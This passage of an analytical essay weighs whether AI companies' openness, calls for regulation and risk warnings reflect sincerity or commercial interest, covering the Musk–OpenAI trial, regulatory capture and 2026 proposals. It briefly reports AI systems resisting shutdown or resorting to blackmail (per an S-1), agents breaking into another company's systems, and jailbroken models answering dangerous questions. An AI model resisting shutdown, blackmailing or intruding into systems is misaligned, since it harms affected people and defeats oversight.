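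Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion and that he had never made a $100,000 donation he had planned for the non-profit. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reports that he owned shares in the chip maker Cerebras while OpenAI was planning to buy its chips, and that he had argued for OpenAI to merge with it. He said he had told colleagues about the shares, though not Musk directly.

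The evidence also included Brockman's diary, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). In entries from 2017, Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. He also wrote that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the non-profit if they were setting up a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's side had quoted the diary selectively.

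A diary, like McNaughton's private percentages, is better evidence of motive than a public statement. These entries show Brockman was thinking about personal wealth in 2017 and knew a reassurance to Musk might mislead him. They do not show why OpenAI published its research in 2016 or why it withheld GPT-2.

Two other witnesses, the former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that he had not been telling the truth. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she would have risked a perjury charge by lying. If she was right, outsiders should give little weight to Altman's word on whether OpenAI has followed its own safety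 procedures, though this would not affect the credibility of published evaluations that others can repeat.

Musk, the plaintiff, had interests of his own. He founded a rival, xAI, the year before he sued, and OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. He had also wanted OpenAI to become a business. OpenAI's December 2024 post reproduces the registration of a for-profit company that he created for it in September 2017, and describes his demands for majority ownership and full control. Brockman, a defendant in the case, testified that Musk wanted control partly because he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars, according to Geo News' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonise Mars, helped turn OpenAI 'for profit'*. Brockman's testimony may be self-interested, but anyone can inspect the registration.

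Musk's explanation for leaving OpenAI's board in 2018 was also incomplete. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) recounts that he cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was also developing AI. By OpenAI's account, he also told his colleagues that their chance of success was zero and that he planned to build a competing AI at Tesla. If so, the conflict was real, but his public explanation left out his pessimism about OpenAI and his plan to compete with it.

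The damages Musk sought, up to $150 billion, would have gone to OpenAI's non-profit foundation, so he had less to gain directly than most plaintiffs, although a victory could have crippled his competitor. His "Yup" makes it harder to accept that he expected complete openness for ever. His interests are also a reason to be cautious about his testimony on what he believed in 2015, but they have no bearing on what Brockman wrote in a diary.

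On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that Musk had missed the three-year limit for his claims. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Under the verdict form, jurors did not have to decide whether a late claim was justified (Mondaq, 2026, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*), so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

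Both sides made claims that the jury had not decided. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attack on a competitor. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) quotes a statement in which Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when. Musk promised to appeal but had not yet done so by mid-August, when Mondaq's account ends. His claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition were still pending, and the judge had appointed a mediator.

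### Pretext or mixed motives

Mixed motives fit the evidence on OpenAI's early openness better than a pretext does. OpenAI published its research in those years and gave away software for training and testing AI. Recruitment also depended on real openness, since researchers who joined to publish would soon have noticed if they couldn't. The founders misled people mainly about how long the openness would last.

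The case for later secrecy is harder to judge. Sutskever made the safety argument in a private email in January 2016, more than four years before OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, so the company did not think of it only when it had something to sell. But a person can sincerely hold a reason that plays little part in a particular decision. By 2023 competition was probably enough on its own to keep GPT-4's details secret, and Sutskever said as much, so safety may have added to the case for secrecy without changing the outcome.

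Safety and competition both favoured secrecy in 2023, so observers could not tell from OpenAI's behaviour then which mattered more. The two began to favour different policies in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. Later that month Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not all of his colleagues agreed. In August OpenAI released two large language models for anyone to download, its first such release since GPT-2.

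Sutskever, who had since left the company, had predicted less sharing as AI became more powerful, but OpenAI was now sharing more. Competition explains the timing better than safety does. But OpenAI had also postponed the release for further safety tests, in which its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. A company that cared only about its rivals would have had little reason to wait, unless it feared bad publicity if something went wrong.

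## AI companies' requests for regulation

OpenAI's decisions about openness applied only to its own models. Since 2023, OpenAI and other frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) have also asked governments for rules that would bind their competitors. They cite public safety. Critics suspect them of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

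### Bootleggers and Baptists

The American economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the government in 1976. He wanted to cut the cost of rules, but some of the companies subject to them were afraid he would succeed. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because legal sellers can't compete with them that day.

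The bootlegger's profit doesn't show that the law is bad. Whether closing bars on Sundays helps a town depends on things like how much less people drink, which anyone can study without knowing who paid for the campaign. But the bootlegger's support does give voters a reason to read the law closely. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, written 16 years later, Yandle noted that people who profit from a rule care most about its details. Bootleggers would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want less competition but don't want people to drink less.

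One of Yandle's examples is a 1977 law that made every new coal-fired power station install costly scrubbers, which clean the smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirtier coal in the eastern United States, because new stations could no longer avoid paying for scrubbers by burning cleaner coal. Yandle looks for rules that demand a particular technology, exempt what existing firms already have, or treat newcomers more strictly, which he takes as clues that somebody is profiting.

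Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published that June, applied the bootleggers and Baptists theory to AI. The venture capitalist's Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI threatened humanity. His bootleggers were chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected them from start-ups and free software. The following month, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying on a podcast, "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel." The rest of the essay argued that AI would not kill everyone or ruin society. He needed those arguments because the Baptists could still be right about AI even if he was right about the chief executives.

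### Licensing in Washington and lobbying in Brussels

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards. He added that the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects.

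On 20 June 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology. In a document that Time obtained from the European Commission, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. Officials had been considering whether to class all general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have brought stricter duties. The version that the European Parliament approved that month did not class them all this way.

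Altman could consistently believe that future models would need licences and that GPT-3 did not belong in the high-risk class. But asking for licensing placed little immediate burden on OpenAI because Congress had no licensing bill close to passing, while the European rules would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling. A senator who knew about the European lobbying when Altman asked for licensing could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI might resist the details of a real bill.

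In 2024, California's SB 1047 tested AI companies' requests for regulation. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The state could sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first asked for changes that would weaken the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of those changes, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered, supported the bill.

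Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. One of his objections was that the cost threshold protecting small companies would also exempt smaller models that might be just as dangerous as the most expensive ones.

Altman had expressed the same preference for federal rules in the Senate, so OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 did not contradict his testimony. But a company that would rather have no rules could also say it prefers federal ones while Congress fails to pass any. Anthropic's qualified support is slightly better evidence of sincerity, because the governor might well have signed the bill.

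### Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy work, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark thought people who looked closely at AI would find real creatures they did not fully understand. He said he was optimistic about what the technology could do and also deeply afraid of it.

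David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on the social network X. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article sympathetic to Sacks, quotes him accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups.

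Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that the company preferred a federal standard and had supported a California law, SB 53, only because Congress had not produced one. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Amodei pointed out that its main requirements do not apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

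The point about customers is only a partial answer to the charge. Start-ups that build products on Claude pay Anthropic, but start-ups that train their own models compete with it, and a rule could burden only the competitors. The exemption is a better answer because anyone can read it in the law.

In May 2025, Sacks had said that losing control of superintelligent AI and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, though he thought people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. Whether he was right about that does not depend on whether Clark's fear was sincere or on Anthropic's commercial interests.

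### The proposals of 2026

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require developers to test their models for severe risks, publish the results and hire outside auditors every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would evaluate models before release. The law would replace state laws on the same risks, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

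Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that most commentary on OpenAI's blueprint asked why the company had written it, while she asks what it would take to make it work. She finds that the federal evaluators could not block a model, and that a company could release one if the evaluators missed their deadline. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", and there are no agreed methods yet for measuring some of the dangers it covers. If Congress cancelled the state laws before building the federal system, there might be a period with neither.

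Anthropic (2026) published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. It goes further because it would let a government agency fine developers, stop them from releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Amodei (2026) asked for more again on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Newly trained frontier models would have to wait 60 to 90 days before working on their own improvement, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

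In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. It would require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews, and bring state laws on frontier safety under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI's lobbyists support some of its provisions, according to Washington Examiner reporting cited in the opinion newsletter amuse on X (*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*). In September, OpenAI also endorsed four pending California bills.

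### Who would pay

President Trump dismissed these requests in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Yandle's work suggests that industries often ask for regulation, but seldom for rules they expect to ruin them.

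*What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a Malone News newsletter that accuses the AI companies of regulatory capture, gives the example of Chicago's big meatpackers. They supported federal inspection because it let them sell in Europe again. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the packers fought mainly over who should pay for it, and the Treasury ended up paying. Their smaller competitors also had to meet the new requirements. The newsletter treats this as a warning, but the packers' profits do not show that inspection left customers worse off.

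Anthropic's framework would put most of the cost of compliance on large companies. It would cover only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Even then, a developer would be exempt unless its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold," Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED. WIRED replied that a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars, so a handful of promising startups could meet it.

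Those few start-ups are also the most likely to take business from Anthropic. If testing, auditing and reporting cost every company $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, but 0.1% for one with $20 billion. Khan similarly compares the audits in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. OpenAI promises not to lock today's industry structure into law, but its blueprint doesn't specify the threshold or who pays.

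The FRONTIER Act deals with this better. By the newsletter's account, it reserves the strictest continuing reviews for companies that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. OpenAI easily meets both conditions, while a start-up that had just reached $500 million would face lighter duties. This is the reverse of Yandle's clue, in which newcomers face the stricter rules. The newsletter's remaining concern is that a shortage of licensed reviewers could leave a growing company waiting for a review while its money runs out.

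All these proposals would bind the companies that made them, but a rule changes little for a company that already follows it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws that passed resemble what the industry was already doing, while the strictest bills failed. A company's support for those laws is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a rule it disliked. Such laws can still be useful, because they stop a company from quietly abandoning its safety practices when those practices become inconvenient.

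Anthropic already keeps newly trained frontier models out of work on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei's speed limit would make the legal minimum at least four times as long. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei said the company needed the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend).

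A company that voluntarily slows down has a commercial reason to want its competitors slowed down too. The same article reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A waiting period for everyone would hurt Anthropic less than one it kept alone. But a company that sincerely feared self-improving AI would want a common rule for the same reason, so the request doesn't show which motive is stronger. The voluntary delay is better evidence, provided that Anthropic really could have started training in November, and for now outsiders have only the company's word that it could.

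### What Anthropic asked for in private

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also describe the draft, so readers can compare it with the published framework.

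| | Public framework, June | Private draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophe, or missing or inadequate safety reports and evaluations | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |
| Source of the danger | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or automated research that adds to these risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control |
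| Who decides | An agency, either directly or by going to court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Payment of evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; suggests shared or government funding | Developers may pay them directly if the fee does not depend on the result |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |

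Anthropic's private request was therefore weaker than its public one in several ways. The draft relies on going to court, a mild option for enforcement, and also requires imminent danger, which would make a model much harder to stop. This does not openly contradict the framework, which listed going to court as one option. But a legislator who had read only the framework would have expected a tougher bill.

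Some of the criticism went too far. Zeteo wrote that Anthropic would let a model kill or badly hurt as many as 50 people at a time, but the figure limits only when the government could block a model. Anthropic's framework would still let victims sue under state law. Anthropic did not invent the figure, and Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft used the same numbers to define catastrophic risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Accounts of that draft don't make clear whether it would also let victims sue under state law.

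Anthropic may have weakened its proposal because it wanted weak rules, or because it thought a Republican Congress would pass nothing stronger. The second explanation will soon be easier to test. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January and that their leaders want to pass an AI law. If Anthropic is still circulating the October terms then, its talk of a speed limit will deserve less weight.

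OpenAI's position is also hard to judge from its public statements alone. In August 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI laws. That November the fund announced it would campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In its blueprint, OpenAI later treated that act as part of the consensus Congress should build on. Brockman gave his own money, so this does not prove that OpenAI acted against its stated position. But a legislator could reasonably ask which side the company's leaders would take in a close vote.

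### Cheaper models that anyone can run

Anyone may download and run open-weight models, so companies can use them on their own computers instead of paying OpenAI or Anthropic for access. Many of the best are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that these models were just over four months behind the leading closed American models. It also cites a July Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American officials about powerful Chinese models.

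Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" that the companies asked for slower development just as cheaper rivals caught up, though she also thinks they are genuinely worried about safety. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, likewise believes many of the companies mean what they say, but he doesn't want governments to let them form a "safety cartel".

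The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Altman asked for licences in 2023, when open-weight models were much further behind. There were also other reasons for concern in the summer of 2026, including an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Safety rules could still burden open-weight developers more than others, even without mentioning them. Anthropic's framework would let an agency restrict access to a model already in use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply by changing a setting, but one that has released the weights cannot recall the copies. Being unable to recall them is also a real safety problem. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that people already distribute modified versions that answer dangerous questions the original models would decline.

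The proposed thresholds would exempt small open-weight developers, and American law has limited reach over developers in China. The companies would get more protection from Chinese competition through other policies they support, especially restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. OpenAI reportedly now backs such a bill, and Amodei wants existing export controls to stay. The charge of protectionism would look much stronger if Congress passed those measures without any domestic safety duties and the companies stopped asking for them.

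The leading laboratories also want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats such as distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model to copy a better one. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring companies that use the exemption to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models pass independent safety tests. A company that wanted only to cooperate on security could accept this condition more easily than one that wanted to keep cheap competitors out. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since a company might sincerely believe the releases are unsafe.

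### The opponents' investments

Opponents of regulation also have money at stake. Andreessen's firm, a16z, has invested in AI developers, including Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks held stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI while advising the president on it. He denied using his position to benefit himself. He now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

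Yandle's theory applies equally to campaigns against regulation. Some people oppose AI regulation because they believe in open technology or fear government control, while investors in AI companies gain from lower costs. a16z describes the groups that support oversight as a mix of idealists and opportunists, and says it built its own political programme to stand up for "builders and innovators". A sceptical reader could describe a16z and its allies as the same kind of mix.

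The claim by investors like a16z that regulation would crush start-ups does not fit the proposals very well. SB 1047, SB 53 and Anthropic's framework would each have left nearly all start-ups unaffected. The claim is more plausible for the few start-ups that train frontier models, and these investors own shares in some of them. But a16z's private spending matches its public position, since it openly opposes many AI rules and funds candidates who agree.

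According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product harms them, instead of having the government approve models. Liability laws usually apply to small companies too, so his proposal could cost the firms he invests in. But in a catastrophe, liability would restrain a small company much less than a large one, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Liability would also take effect only after somebody had been hurt.

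He has a better argument against approval. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a new federal body, which he said Amodei supported, as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in line for tests while China caught up. OpenAI's blueprint avoids this by letting companies release a model when the evaluators run late, but this makes the safeguard much weaker. Under a stricter law, the wait would depend on how many qualified evaluators there were and how long each test took, both of which Congress could find out before it voted.

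## AI companies' warnings about their own models

In May 2023, two weeks after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Sam Altman signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many academic scientists. The statement required no action, so the companies gave up little by signing it. The warning may also have helped them, because investors and customers could conclude that a technology able to end humanity must be very powerful.

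### The advertising charge

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and by autumn 2026 many commentators were making the same charge against the whole industry. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026) says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories attract press coverage and impress investors.

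Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real, but says that a warning can work as a sales pitch whether or not the speaker intends it to. Someone who hears that AI could wipe out civilisation may well assume that it can also handle routine work such as office email.

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. The commercials emphasize themes such as efficiency and offer help with things like running a book club or writing a child's fan letter. So companies seem to prefer selling convenience when they pay to reach consumers. The charge that their warnings are advertising makes more sense if the audience is investors and large business customers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* draws this distinction, observing that talk of danger frightens the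 public but helps companies raise money by suggesting that only a few of them can build AI safely.

Critics have suggested other motives. Some think the companies want to distract people from harm that AI is already doing, and others suspect regulatory capture. Breakthrough Journal mentions a suspicion that AI executives want a slowdown because they have spent too much on a race nobody can win. These motives are hard to reconcile. A company trying to save money might sincerely ask for a slowdown, but one trying to excite investors would not normally ask to delay the products those investors are funding unless it expected nobody to act on the request.

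Saving money is a poor explanation in Anthropic's case, because the company has already promised to spend so much. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers. It will owe that money no matter how its business does, so a slowdown could spare it only further commitments.

### Warnings and share sales in 2026

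In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only selected organisations use it, because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Software makers can check vulnerabilities in their own products, so they did not have to trust Anthropic on all of these claims.

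A restricted release can attract attention, as GPT-2's did, but it can also save computing power. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports that by June customer demand had strained Anthropic's supply of computing power. That doesn't show that a shortage influenced the decision in April, and Anthropic's next release fits the stated reason better than it fits a shortage. In June Anthropic offered the public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and passed sensitive requests about hacking to a weaker model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, Anthropic said these safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, so they can't have saved much computing power. But Anthropic had arranged more capacity by then, so scarcity may still have mattered in April.

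Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. The government was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, which might have made officials quicker to act. But the Future of Life Institute reports similar restrictions on a later OpenAI model, so hostility to Anthropic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Because the officials had no AI model to sell, their alarm is better evidence of danger than the companies' own warnings.

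The events that critics cite most often also happened in June. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Later that week it called for an internationally coordinated slowdown or pause in frontier development. On 8 June, OpenAI filed its own papers, and Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body that could slow development when necessary. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, said this talk looked like "pre-IPO marketing", according to an AFP report in The Star, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*.

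The timing is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. AFP points out that OpenAI had been calling since 2023 for an international authority that could limit how fast AI's capabilities grow, so it would probably have made a similar proposal without an IPO. OpenAI could still have chosen that week because investors were paying attention.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei asked AI companies to coordinate on slowing down. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion, including private sales of shares, and that the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price.

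Anthropic's seven founders stood to gain a great deal if the warnings raised the share price. Their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They sold more than 23 million shares for about $1.9 billion, or little more than 1% of what they owned. Selling so little suggests that they didn't privately think the stock was worthless, but only weakly, because founders usually keep most of their shares at first to avoid alarming buyers.

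OpenAI hasn't gone public yet, but its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Altman told a conference in November that OpenAI would list sooner or later, but that some things are easier for a private company when crucial decisions about safety have to be made (askanews, *OpenAI, Altman*). Yeni Şafak reports another reason for waiting, which is to see how the market receives Anthropic. Either reason could be enough on its own to make OpenAI wait, so the delay is weak evidence of how much weight Altman gives to safety.

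### Whether the warnings would have come anyway

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that theories attributing AI companies' warnings to hidden motives are clearly false. He claims that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very foolish. Alexander has worried about AI for a long time himself, having written the essay on openness that Hassabis sent to Musk in 2016.

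His evidence about outside experts is the most useful to a listener who wants to know whether AI is dangerous. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak publicly about the danger, and Bengio began speaking about it the same year.

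The driver in the first example needed to know whether the mechanic would have recommended new brakes without the bonus. For the general warning about AI, these researchers come close to answering a similar question, because most of them gain nothing when Anthropic's share price rises. Their opinion also doesn't depend on AI companies issuing warnings of their own.

Alexander goes further than this evidence allows when he says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders. He gives a survey figure for researchers in general but none for company employees. Outside experts also can't confirm claims about what only the companies have seen, such as how an unreleased model behaved in a test. And skill at building AI may not make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for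 assuming that the people who make the technology must know best.

Some of the people Alexander lists as outsiders have ties to AI companies. He includes Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes Christiano as a current member of OpenAI's board. People who offer reassurance can have interests too. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

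Amodei and Altman warned about AI years before 2026, so they cannot have invented the danger to sell shares that year. In October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long discussion of the risk from superintelligence. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told an interviewer that he hoped AI laboratories could learn to cooperate on safety.

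This shows that they were sincere then, but not that they would have given each of the recent warnings without a commercial reason. In September, Amodei said that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. His beliefs in 2013 are not evidence for that timeline. A person can also sincerely hold a belief, build a company on it, and then find the belief harder to give up because the company depends on it.

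Alexander's evidence also suggests that OpenAI's leaders had different motives. He quotes a New Yorker article about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley presented executives with ways to avoid a dangerous race between laboratories, perhaps through a coalition, but he recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. That fits Brockman's diary entries from the same year. As with the American officials who planned the war in Vietnam, a listener may learn little about one leader's motive from evidence about another's.

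The claim that a plot would be foolish is weaker on its own, because executives sometimes do foolish things, but it has some merit. Warnings of extinction invite regulation and public hostility, and lawyers can quote them if a product later does harm. Whether the warnings make commercial sense depends on how investors respond to them, and in October Anthropic had to address investors directly.

### What Anthropic told investors

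An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must publish a registration statement, known as an S-1, that describes its business and risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic's S-1 ran to 335 pages, 93 of them about risks. In it, the company said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, had listed its risks in 38 pages.

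Even an insincere company would have included this warning, although it appears to go against Anthropic's interest, since few sellers tell buyers that the product could kill them. American law lets investors sue a company that hides an important risk from them, and Anthropic's chief executive had been describing this one in public for years, so leaving it out would have been reckless. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, had argued in September that Anthropic could talk about danger with little consequence until it had to put its views in a document that its officers must sign.

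What a filing emphasizes is more informative, because the law leaves companies more choice about that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If the company's warnings were meant mainly to impress investors, the filing should have contained the most dramatic version. Its mild wording therefore counts against the simplest form of the charge that the warnings are advertising.

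Anthropic's S-1 filing counts against its candour. Somebody who read only Amodei's essays would expect the company to be ready to sacrifice much more than its S-1 suggests. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei, a month later, asked Congress to slow down.

The founders did use danger as a selling point in one place, their letter to prospective shareholders. The Associated Press reported that the letter says they started Anthropic in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". They presented Anthropic as the company that takes the danger seriously, which differs from the pitch Serazio describes. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that Amodei had built the company's brand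 around safety. Customers who want a careful supplier may pay for that, so Anthropic can profit from its warnings even if they are sincere.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

The evidence fits mixed motives better than a pretext. As with the mechanic and his bonus, someone who learns what Amodei stands to gain should treat his recent warnings as almost no evidence about his sincerity, and rely on what she already knew. That includes the discussion of 2013, which puts the chance that he is sincere well above 50%.

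### Sincere people who are wrong

In September 2026, a month before Alexander's essay, *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) accepted that the people giving the warnings believe them. Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, thinks they are mistaken. He argues that nearly everybody in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clear thinking whose members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions.

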